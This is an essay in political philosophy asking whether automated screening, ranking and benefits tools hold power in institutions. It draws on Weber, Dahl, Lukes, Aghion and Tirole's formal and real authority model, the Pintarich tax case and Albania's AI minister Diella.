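# When a Tool Without Intentions Holds Power in an Institution

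## What is handed over when a machine classifies, filters, ranks or evaluates

Institutions make decisions about large numbers of people. Employers choose among applicants, banks choose among borrowers, and welfare offices decide who receives a benefit and how much. Many institutions now give part of this work to software. In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical account of power and AI, Lazar (2024) lists housing, visas, loans, insurance prices and pre-trial detention among the matters that such systems help to settle. The software has no stake in the result and holds no office, and a person with the recognised right to decide often still signs at the end. It is harder to say what the software's help amounts to, because even a seemingly clerical task, such as sorting job applications, may determine who gets the job.

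The *deployer* is the institution that uses the tool in its procedures, and the *vendor* is the company that builds or supplies it. The tool produces an *output*, which may be a label, a score, a rank, a recommendation or a shortlist. A *reviewer* inside the institution receives the output and may accept or reject it, though some procedures have no reviewer. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. These roles can overlap in real cases. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a law article on automated government decisions, describes a public benefits system in Colorado for which state programmers wrote the policy rules while a contractor built the engine that applied them.

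### Four functions, and how one becomes another

Classifying a case means putting it in one of a fixed set of categories, such as "complete application" or "suspected fraud". The result depends on the case and on how someone has defined the categories. In the simple form, other applications don't affect it. Filtering removes some cases from a pool, and the removed cases go no further.

Ranking puts cases in order against each other, so a rank is always relative. An applicant drops from 50th to 51st when someone stronger applies, even though nothing about her has changed. Evaluating assigns worth, as a number, a grade or a written assessment, by some standard of better and worse. That standard distinguishes evaluation from plain classification. Labelling an applicant "applied from abroad" only classifies her, while labelling her a "weak candidate" also evaluates her.

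The functions convert into one another easily. Suppose a tool gives each applicant *a* a score *v(a)*. Sorting by *v(a)* produces a ranking, ties aside. Keeping only applicants for whom *v(a)* is at least *t* produces a filter, where *t* is the *cut-off*, the score or rank below which a case is dropped or treated differently. The conversion loses information. With a cut-off of 70, applicants who score 69 and 12 are both dropped, and the person who receives the remaining applicants cannot tell which of the dropped ones nearly passed.

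A ranking can exclude people even when the software has no cut-off. Suppose a tool sorts job applications without removing any, but the recruiter only has time to read the first fifty. The applicant ranked 51st is excluded because the recruiter never reaches her application, even though nobody has refused her.

Classification becomes filtering when a category carries a consequence, and this can happen before there is a case to review. Citron describes Florida's online benefits system, which required applicants to pick their status from a menu. In 2005 the menu had no option for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. The website was the only way to apply, so eligibility workers could not overrule the exclusion.

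How a ranking affects applicants depends on how many places there are and whether anyone considers the applicants ranked below the cutoff. A company may be right that its tool "only ranks" and still have told applicants very little about how the ranking affects them.

### A thousand applicants for one job

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people apply for one vacancy at a company. A vendor's screening tool passes 50 applications to a recruiter, who interviews 5 people, and a panel of managers hires 1. All thousand applicants are decision subjects. The recruiter is the reviewer, but only of the 50 applications that reach her. The tool performs all four functions here in sequence: it scores each application, sorts the applications by score, removes all but the top 50 and labels those "recommended".

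The score depends on a series of human choices. The company wants somebody who will do the job well, but no one can measure that from an application. So someone has to choose a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the tool predicts or scores in place of what the institution cares about. It might be the appraisal marks of past employees, how long they stayed, or whether earlier recruiters invited people with similar records to interview. Each could produce a different fifty applicants. A tool built on length of stay will favour applicants who resemble the employees who stayed, including those who stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

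*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes this substitution in several kinds of institution, where need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and opportunity becomes an eligibility cut-off. Drawing on earlier work by Passi and Barocas, Ji argues that choosing targets, proxies and categories involves value judgments as well as technical ones. This conceptual argument seems right, but someone would have to run the comparison to find out how much a different proxy would change a particular shortlist.

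Someone also chooses the material the tool works from. For a trained model, they select the past cases in which the software finds its patterns. A company has appraisal marks only for people it hired, so its records don't show how rejected candidates would have done. For a language model, which takes instructions in ordinary text, much of the equivalent choice is made in the prompt. Somebody writes down what the job needs and what should count against a candidate, and the model's earlier training determines how it handles whatever the prompt leaves vague.

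Older systems that apply explicit rules, like those Citron studied, don't avoid these problems, because a programmer first has to translate the rules into code. Citron's example is the American food stamp programme, which limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help. The limit had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions, which in turn referred to others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

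Someone also sets the cut-off, since the scores don't determine it. A cut-off of 50 may reflect how many files a recruiter can read in a week, or it may be the vendor's default, which nobody at the company thought to change.

It is hard to identify who rejected the applicant ranked 51st, because many people contributed to the outcome. An engineer chose the proxy, someone assembled the data, and a manager set the cutoff at 50. The panel has the right to hire but has never heard of this applicant. The recruiter may reject any output she receives, but this applicant's result was never sent to her.

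### From Weber's office to the benefits computer

Offices processed people by rule long before they had computers. In *Bureaucracy*, published posthumously in 1921, the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern office, in private firms as much as in the state, as a structure of fixed responsibilities, ranks, written files, trained staff and general rules. He compared its superiority over other forms of organisation to the superiority of machines over production without them. For Weber, handling business objectively meant following calculable rules "without regard for persons". He wrote that a bureaucracy becomes more perfect the more completely it removes love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation from official work.

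An official who wants nothing from the case is an old ideal. Weber saw no conflict between this impersonality and domination, the word he used for bureaucratic rule. But the office he described kept files and let the governed appeal, in a regulated way, from a lower office to a higher one. A screening tool may lack these features. Weber also remarked in passing that the bureaucratic apparatus can get in the way of treating each case as its particulars require.

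Real offices never came very close to the ideal. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that "street-level bureaucrats", the public employees who deal directly with citizens, have so much discretion that their decisions effectively become the policy. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) asked how computers affected that discretion. One of their two cases was the Dutch student grant system.

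At first, the system ran on personal judgment. Officials knew most of their students, telephoned some of them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department might see a student arrive by car and conclude that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

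The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it. For the computer to print decisions from a template, someone had to define the categories of decision and then the information each category required. By the early 1980s, officials still formally assessed every application, but they could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, which Bovens and Zouridis describe as pressing a button.

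A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Clerks then typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. As applicants began to enter their own data, the typists were no longer needed, and the agency moved towards what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, where staff build and maintain systems but handle no individual cases.

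Their other case, traffic fines, went through the first part of this change in a single step. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The new system used cameras and fixed penalties, and a missing sign no longer made a difference.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts. These people decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect, and their choices apply to every citizen at once. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

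Bovens and Zouridis base their argument on only two agencies in one country, and they limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases within a legal framework. They also take the gains from automation seriously, for example that an expert system won't be swayed by seeing who came by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson on comparable agencies, which found that legal quality rose when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. This suggests that combining partial software support with human judgment is not necessarily a safe compromise.

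Hiring fits the Dutch pattern imperfectly, since no statute specifies who deserves the job, but the vocabulary is still useful. When a company has a thousand applicants, the fifty on the recruiter's list face a screen-level bureaucracy, in which a person works from what the software proposes. The other 950 face a system-level bureaucracy, in which no person handles their case.

American administrative law lets the public take part in making general rules, and it gives people notice and a hearing when their individual cases are decided. Citron argued that an automated system makes rules and decides cases in a single operation, without the safeguards of either process. In Colorado, between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in the state's benefits system. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients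 with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Newspapers reported the fault, but correcting it still took about two years. Altogether the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and miscalculated benefits.

Eligibility workers in Colorado, California and Texas checked and finalised the computer's results, but vast numbers of errors still went through. Citron infers that fully automated systems and "mixed" ones, which include a person, differ less in practice than they appear to. Her explanation is that people trust automated systems as resistant to error, so they stop looking for contrary information.

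That is probably only part of the explanation. By Citron's own account, the Colorado workers also entered fictitious data to get around the system's faults, so at least some of them knew the outputs were wrong and had no proper way to change them. Believing a wrong output is a different problem from being unable to correct it, though the result may be the same for the patient left without insurance.

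According to a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, programmers put erroneous rules into benefits systems more often by mistake or through inattention than on purpose. People lost benefits under policies that no legislature had passed and that often nobody had wanted.

It is hard to say when this counts as power. In the hiring example, if software puts the thousand applications in alphabetical order and the recruiter reads them all with equal care, hardly anyone would say that the software has power over the applicants. If the software scores the applications and sends out 950 rejections overnight, many people would say that it does, or that whoever installed it does. The *threshold* at which a tool's part in a procedure counts as an exercise of power lies somewhere between these two cases.

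When the company keeps the right to hire and the tool has no intentions, where that threshold lies may depend on what happens to cases below the cut-off, whether someone reviews them and could change the result, and how different the outcome would have been with another tool or none. Lazar also asks whether software past that threshold exercises power itself or is still only an instrument of the people who put it in place. The answers depend partly on whether power requires intention, which philosophers dispute.

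## Whether power requires intention

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". By that definition, the screening tool in the hiring example has no power, because it intends nothing. The company has some, since it wanted a shorter list and got one. But suppose the tool also drops applicants with gaps in their careers, which nobody at the company intended. By Russell's definition, nobody exercised power in excluding them. Nor did the Colorado programmers whose faulty rule took Medicaid from cancer patients exercise power over those patients, if they wrote the rule by mistake. The definition thus has the odd result that a careless institution has less power than a careful one that does the same things to people.

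Weber admired officials who want nothing from a case, but his definition of power requires a will. In *Economy and Society*, he defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The definition doesn't require anyone to actually resist. The 950 rejected applicants don't, and most of them won't know there was anything to resist, but the company would probably get its way if they did. The tool has no will to carry out, so it doesn't hold power under this definition.

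The American political scientist Robert Dahl dropped the will in *The Concept of Power* (1957). For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined a man on a street corner who commands the cars to keep to the right, as they were going to do anyway. A policeman at a junction, by contrast, makes cars turn that would have gone straight on, and only the policeman has power. Dahl also proposed a measure of it:

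*M* = P(B does *x* | A does *w*) − P(B does *x* | A does not do *w*)

Here P stands for probability and the bar means "given that". In the hiring example, *w* is the tool putting an applicant on the shortlist and *x* is the recruiter inviting her to an interview. A shortlisted applicant has on average a 5 in 50 chance of an interview and the others have none, so *M* is 0.1. No term in the formula stands for intention, although Dahl did say that he was describing a relation among people. In the formula, B is the recruiter, whose behaviour the tool changes, rather than the rejected applicant, who doesn't get the job but does nothing differently.

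Lazar starts from Dahl's idea of power and widens it. He distinguishes "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", which is a social relation. Alice can have power over Bob by changing his options, by shaping his beliefs and desires, or by directly making his life go better or worse. If she breaks his arm, she has exercised power over him even if he does nothing as a result.

Steven Lukes, a political theorist, objected in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that people also exercise power by doing nothing. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American towns. Gary, Indiana, which depended on US Steel, controlled its air pollution years later than a neighbouring town did, although the company hardly had to lobby. Lukes also thought that power could be unintended. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know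 about the danger, provided they could have found out. He thought it pointless to speak of power when a company could not have known of the harm, as with cigarette makers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

Lukes thought we look for power in order to assign responsibility, so he looked for people or organisations that could have acted differently. His view gives a deployer much less room for excuses than Russell's definition does, but it also means that the tool itself cannot hold power.

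Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), treated power as an ability, which people have whether or not they use it. Following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, he warned against confusing power with its exercise or with its "vehicle", the thing that gives someone the power. A rich man who never spends anything still has the power to buy a house, and his money is only the vehicle of that power. A sceptic could likewise say that a screening tool is only a vehicle of power and doesn't hold any itself.

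### The argument for power without intention

The argument that a tool can hold power has three premises:

1. Power over people is a capacity to make a significant difference to what they may have, know or do.
2. Something can have this capacity without intending anything.
3. Some tools that institutions use have this capacity.

Premise 1 adapts Lazar's description of automated systems that substantially determine what people may know and have, and what their options are. The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 only answers an objection, and it is close to a truism given premise 1, because drugs and speed bumps make a difference to people without having intentions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should therefore argue that premise 1 is too loose or that the tools in question make no difference of their own.

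Premise 1 is too loose as it stands. A flood that destroys homes and closes roads affects what people have more than most screening tools will, but a river has power over the residents only as a figure of speech. Russell could explain this by the river's lack of intentions. Another explanation is that no institution treats the water level as settling who gets what. Suppose a water authority opens a sluice to save one valley and floods another that its engineers forgot about. The people in the second valley are subject to the authority's power, though nobody intended to flood them. A lack of intention therefore can't be what distinguishes the natural flood from this one.

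So premise 1 should cover only differences that arise under an arrangement in which people treat the result as settling the matter. A lottery would still qualify. Some oversubscribed schools draw lots to decide who gets in, but it sounds wrong to say that the draw has power over the families. That power belongs to the people who chose a lottery and fixed the number of places. A fair draw uses no standard of who ought to get in. Running it again would select different children, but no kind of child would have a better chance than before. By contrast, changing the proxy in a scoring model can move whole groups of applicants up or down.

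A statute contains a standard, and a statute that stops benefits after three months makes a significant difference to people, through an institution, by a rule that could have been different. The statute has no intentions. The legislators who passed it had intentions, probably conflicting ones, and they may all be dead. Even so, most people would say that a legislature exercises power through a statute, not that the statute holds the power. If the original legislators are gone, the power lies with those who could repeal the statute but leave it in force. Lukes's point about inaction applies to them, and equally to a manager who never changes the vendor's default cut-off.

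Intention isn't enough to give someone power over an outcome. A clerk who must refuse any form with an empty box intends to stamp the refusal, so on Russell's definition she exercises power. But unless she is willing to break the rule, it makes no difference to the person at the counter which clerk serves them, because any other clerk would have stamped the refusal too.

Australia has recently put trained professionals in something like the clerk's position. In November 2025 it made an Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory in aged care, as described in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Human assessors collect data about an older person, and the tool classifies the person's eligibility for funding. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override the result. A Senate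 inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. This figure doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, because people can ask for a review of a correct result and accept an incorrect one. But a change to the software's rules could alter a person's classification even though the assessor's professional judgment can't.

The scoring model in the hiring example passes the amended test. The company treats the top fifty applicants as the pool, and the model ranks them by one standard when someone could have chosen another. How much the choice of standard affects the result is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tools. If every reasonable tool picked the same fifty people, this one would be like the clerk.

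These amendments to premise 1 follow from what people want the concept of power for, though an opponent might object that they were chosen just so that the scoring model would count as having power. Morriss pointed out that we use the concept for several purposes, including assigning blame and judging a society by what it allows its members to do. Blame depends on what someone intended, or at least could have foreseen, so the tool does not count as having power for that purpose. But an applicant who wants to know what her chances depend on does not need a condition about intention, and neither does an inspector judging the hiring procedure.

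### Whose power it is

Even if the tool makes the difference, the power may belong to someone else. Lazar thinks this is true of most automated systems. He treats power as a relation between agents, and he calls these systems "force multipliers" because they let fewer people have larger effects on more lives. He assesses power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one agent has power over). His example of concentration is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes, but Northpointe's chief executive can now do so by preferring one understanding of fairness to another.

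In the hiring example, the company's power over an applicant is narrow because it concerns a single job. A vendor that sells the same tool to hundreds of employers has more concentrated power, even if it never rejects anyone itself.

The difficulty is that these people may not know what their tool does. Lukes's example of the drug company covers many of these cases, because an employer can run the tool on test applications, and its ignorance is no excuse if it doesn't. But a trained model might rely on a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed, and then the employer looks more like the early cigarette makers.

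Lazar allows that a system could hold power itself. Roughly, he thinks A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that applies pre-programmed rules might be only a tool, but one that has learned its own rules and works at a speed and scale beyond its deployer's control might exercise power itself.

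The hiring tool does poorly on these criteria. It substantially affects applicants, but a fixed scoring model always gives the same application the same score, so it is unclear what "the ability to do otherwise" would mean for it. The company can also change the cut-off or cancel the contract. The tool doesn't gain power just because nobody controls what happens to the particular applicant ranked 51st. Similarly, nobody attributes the power in a bombardment to the shells, even though the general who orders it doesn't choose each victim.

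Lazar also considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. These cases seem less clear than he suggests, because the chatbots' makers can retrain or withdraw them. The answer depends on how much control counts as effective, which he doesn't settle.

Other philosophers, among them Sally Haslanger, think people can be subject to social structures as well as to agents. A social structure is a network of roles, incentives and norms that affects people in a regular way, whoever fills the roles. The philosopher Michel Foucault described power relations as "both intentional and nonsubjective", meaning that people pursue aims through them, but no individual chose the overall result. The hiring procedure fits this description well, because it can exclude the 51st applicant even if the engineer, the manager, the recruiter and the panel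 each do a sensible job.

Lazar replies that structures help determine who has power over whom, but that only agents exercise it. The structural view also raises the practical worry that a company would welcome a theory on which nobody in particular rejected anyone. Iris Marion Young offered an answer in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), arguing that people who contribute to an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it, even if none of them is to blame for it. In the hiring example, their means of changing it are very unequal, because the manager can move the cut-off but the recruiter can only ask her to. The structural view explains how the outcome came about, but anyone who wants a different outcome still has to find the people who can change the procedure.

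In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced AI systems are actors in their own right and propose treating them as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They describe this as a functional claim, which requires no view about whether the systems are conscious or are persons. They reason that states and companies count as institutional actors because of their position and their effects on society, so an AI system in a comparable position should count too. They also argue that laws which treat AI as a product or a platform often take effect after design choices have fixed much of the result. This last point seems right, and the Dutch and Colorado systems support it.

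The comparison with companies is weaker because a company can own property, answer a claim and change its policy after it loses in court, and a screening tool can do none of these things. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that they mean only a subset of AI systems, but their list of what current systems do begins with screening job applicants and determining loan approvals, which fairly simple software can do. If having effects is enough to make something a societal actor, an old credit-scoring formula is one, and it is hard to see why a statute isn't. The paper also cites Lukes in calling AI systems power-wielding entities, although Lukes reserved power for agents who could have acted differently. Lazar's view seems better for a tool without intentions. On that view, the tool makes a difference of its own, and the power belongs to those who can change it or stop using it.

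Some newer AI systems plan and carry out long tasks, and people disagree about whether these systems have goals. If they do, even Russell's definition might apply to them. The argument for power without intention doesn't depend on the answer, because its conclusion is only that power doesn't require intention. An AI agent told to screen a thousand applications could also have the goal of finishing the list but no aim concerning the applicant ranked 51st, whose application would still go no further.

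### Domination without a master

In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition that understands freedom as not living under a master. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) describes domination as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone else's choices. The slave of a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could. Domination therefore requires neither actual interference nor bad intentions. But Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate someone, which excludes a mere system or network.

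By this account a screening tool dominates nobody, but the company that uses it may, because it can change the cut-off or the proxy as it likes and the applicants have no say. Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the interests and ideas of the people affected. A perfectly consistent tool can be arbitrary in this sense. A defender of the tool could still argue, with some force, that it makes hiring less erratic, since it holds every application to the same standard whatever mood the recruiter is in. Weber's praise of calculable rules rests on the same thought.

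Dorothea Gädeke put more weight on structure in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). She argued that a mugger who has a victim at his mercy for a few minutes does not dominate the victim by that alone, because domination depends on a standing position that social norms and institutions give one party over another. If domination depends this much on structure, perhaps a structure could dominate people without anyone acting as master. Domination without any agent would require a tool that nobody could stop or replace, and it is hard to think of an institution with one. Even if the vendor has gone bankrupt and no one at the company understands the tool any more, someone there can still switch it off.

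Lazar argues that power used for good ends is justified only if the right people exercise it in the right way. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple supplied the technology for phone apps that warned users about contact with an infected person. To protect privacy, they designed it so that it could not support the manual contact tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar objects that this choice belonged to the health authorities, whether or not the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health. The companies' good intentions don't answer this objection, and a tool's lack of intentions wouldn't either.

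### A letter that was not a decision

The question of intention came before the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the official who took the case, spoke to Pintarich by telephone. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would be "all over and done with". He asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

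Celantano typed some details into a template, and the computer generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. A few weeks later the office told his accountant that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within fourteen days.

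Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest and could not go back on it. All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. Nobody else had considered it either, so the letter did not express a decision.

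Justice Kerr dissented. The office had given Celantano the case, he had the authority to decide it, and he had meant to send a letter. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, a typist gets it wrong and the official signs it without checking. A court order is still a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. Kerr would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand sent out by a dog catcher would fail that test. Kerr also thought the law had to recognise that institutions increasingly make decisions without any human mental process.

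The majority's test partly resembles Russell's view of power, while Kerr's depends on the letter's place in an institution. But the court was deciding whether an official had used a particular legal power, which is a narrower question than whether the letter gave anyone power over Pintarich. The majority could therefore be right about the law without refuting the argument for power without intention. The letter still led a bank to lend money because of a sentence that no official had meant to write.

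Pintarich had borrowed to make a payment that he thought would end the matter, but he still owed nearly all the interest. A later decision had waived a very small part of it, partly because the letter had misled him. The court also ordered him to pay the other side's legal costs. Kerr pointed out that the bank might have suffered too, since it had relied on the same letter.

Pintarich might have done better with another legal argument. At the appeal, the judges raised contract and estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. His lawyers hadn't used either argument at the trial, and the court would not let them introduce one on appeal. The case therefore shows that people in his position may lose if they argue that the office had already decided, but it leaves open whether they have another remedy.

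The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would not arise often. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts this. She cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions in Australian federal law that explicitly let computers make decisions. The count doesn't quite address the majority's point, because under those provisions the computer's result is the decision, and Pintarich had no such provision to rely on. His problem could arise wherever an official sends a letter from a template, and Celantano testified that his office had hundreds of templates. The recipient can't tell whether anyone reached the conclusion in the letter. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. A senior tax official told a Senate committee that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

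By the majority's reasoning, a computer-generated refusal that nobody has considered might not be a decision either. This could mean that the person is not bound by the refusal, or that she has nothing to appeal against. The judges did not settle the point, and they accepted that their general statement about decisions might not apply to every issue.

Australian lawmakers can avoid the problem by assigning the computer's decision to a person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), which advises departments on drafting legislation, requires express legislative authority before a system makes an administrative decision. The legislation must also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or agency head, and it typically provides that the system's decision is "taken to be made by the nominated person".

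A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let the scheme's chief executive automate a broad range of administrative action, according to the Human Technology Institute (2026), a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney. iTnews reports that this includes "evaluative determinations", which the bill's explanatory memorandum defines to include forming "a state of mind". The government was still moving amendments to the bill in the Senate on 18 August (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026).

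A provision of this kind might have helped Pintarich, because he could have pointed to a decision and to the official who had legally made it, although that official might never have heard of him.

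## Formal authority and real authority

Under the Australian drafting rule, a minister can be the legal author of a decision she has never seen. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of how the right to decide becomes separated from actual control inside an organisation. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it, and top executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose. Aghion and Tirole started from Weber, who observed that officials may own none of the machinery they run and still control much of what it does.

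### How a subordinate comes to decide

In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from at least three that look identical at first, or they choose none. Each project would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. If they choose none, both get zero. For each of them, at least one project is bad enough that picking blindly would be a mistake.

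Both then investigate. With probability *E*, the superior learns exactly what every project would bring, and otherwise she learns nothing. The same holds for the subordinate, with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the burden grows with the effort.

The subordinate then makes a recommendation and the superior decides. If she knows what the projects would bring, she picks the one she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only he knows, he recommends his own favourite. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how close their interests are. She accepts it because α*B* is better than zero and she has no information that would help her find a better project. If neither knows, they choose no project.

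Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Here *EB* comes from the cases the superior decides herself, and the rest comes from cases where she approves the subordinate's choice without being able to judge it. Those cases have probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and in them the subordinate has real authority. If she has studied the projects and happens to agree with him, she keeps control, although the result looks the same from outside. The subordinate gains real authority only through *deference*. Deference to a tool means following an output because the tool gave it, not because one's own examination agrees.

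Suppose the company in the hiring example now has the tool recommend an answer on each of the thousand applications, and the recruiter may change any of them. Let *e* be 0.95, meaning that the tool can give a definite recommendation for 95% of applications. If the recruiter has time to study most files, with *E* at 0.8, the tool's real authority is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. She settles 800 applications herself, the tool settles 190, and the last 10 have no informed answer from either. If she has time for only one file in ten, *E* is 0.1 and the tool's real authority is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. She now settles 100 applications and the tool settles 855, although her rights and the software have not changed.

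The multiplication assumes that the recruiter picks applications without regard to how the tool rated them. If she used her hundred readings on the applications nearest the cut-off, she might control more of the doubtful cases than calculated here. Under the company's original procedure, she can't do this for the 950 dropped applications, because they never reach her and *E* is 0.

It is shorthand to say that the tool "has" real authority, because the people who chose the proxy and the cut-off control its output.

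### Why a good subordinate gets less supervision

The superior in the model also chooses how much to investigate. She stops when more effort would no longer be worth the benefit, which is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. If α is 0.9 and the subordinate is informed half the time, this is 0.55*B*. If he is informed 95% of the time, it drops to 0.145*B*, so she has roughly a quarter as much reason to investigate for herself.

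Citron attributed the errors that benefits workers let through to misplaced trust in computers. In the model, the superior checks less because checking has become a poor use of her time, without misplacing her trust. The subordinate gains real authority as a result. A company that buys a better screening tool should expect its recruiters to read fewer files, even if they are conscientious and understand the tool's limits.

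Aghion and Tirole found several other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. An urgent decision leaves the superior less time to check his proposal, and if she thinks her interests are close enough to his, she approves it without checking. A superior with many subordinates can give each of them less attention. Reversing a decision may also take a lot of money or effort once work has begun, so she steps in only if a great deal is at stake. A recruiter who has to write a justification each time she rejects a recommendation faces a similar obstacle on a small scale.

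But in Aghion and Tirole's model, losing control also has a benefit. The subordinate's reward for investigating is proportional to (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is the private benefit he gets from his favourite project, so he works harder when his superior is less likely to overrule him. They conclude that the best-run firm always gives its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because subordinates can believe that a manager won't interfere if she is too busy to do so.

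### What changes with a tool

A screening tool's *e* stays at 0.95 whether the recruiter reads 800 files or none. If she is too busy to read them, the company loses control without gaining extra initiative. The tool does save her hours, which may be worth a lot, but a manager can't defend her overload on the ground that it improves the tool's performance.

The tool has no favourite project either, so α has to measure how well the proxy fits the company's purpose instead of how closely two parties' interests align. If the tool scores applicants by how long similar employees stayed, α depends on how good the employees who stay longest are at the job. In the model both parties know α, but a real company often doesn't, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose the recruiter believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.5. With *e* at 0.95, she will think the gain from looking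 is 0.145*B* when it is 0.525*B*, and she will look far too little by her own standards. An average α can also hide the fact that the proxy fits one group of applicants well and another badly.

Spot checks can't deter a tool, because it doesn't expect to be overruled. If the recruiter overturns ten recommendations on Monday, she will get the same kind of recommendation on Tuesday unless someone changes the system. This differs from the models of tax evasion or embezzlement that Aghion and Tirole contrast with their own, where everyone knows what counts as misconduct and more checking makes people behave better. The people at the vendor do expect customers to overrule the tool. They may improve a product that is often overruled, or they may learn which outputs customers accept without complaint, which aren't necessarily the accurate ones.

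Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warned that the count can mislead, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled won't propose what he really wants. A tool doesn't censor itself, so its *override rate*, the share of its outputs that reviewers reject or change, avoids this problem. But a low rate could mean either that the recruiter checked the files and agreed or that she never opened them.

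### Albania's AI minister

The software Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's e-Albania website. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) describes how a presidential decree that September authorised the prime minister, Edi Rama, to create a virtual ministry, after which he appointed Diella minister of public procurement. Rama promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, while the government gave no details about who would supervise it.

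Rama argues for the appointment on the grounds that software has no private interests. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that he told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, and that he called Albania a country of cousins, where fully impartial dealings are difficult. In the model's terms, he was saying that the subordinate has no *b*. That may be true of the software, but the people who choose its criteria and data do have private interests.

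Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation continues, no court has convicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. A tender process depends on bidders who dare to complain, and they can be intimidated even if Diella cannot. 24 Ore's *OCCRP* quotes Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation, who thinks the main question is who controls the data and guarantees its integrity.

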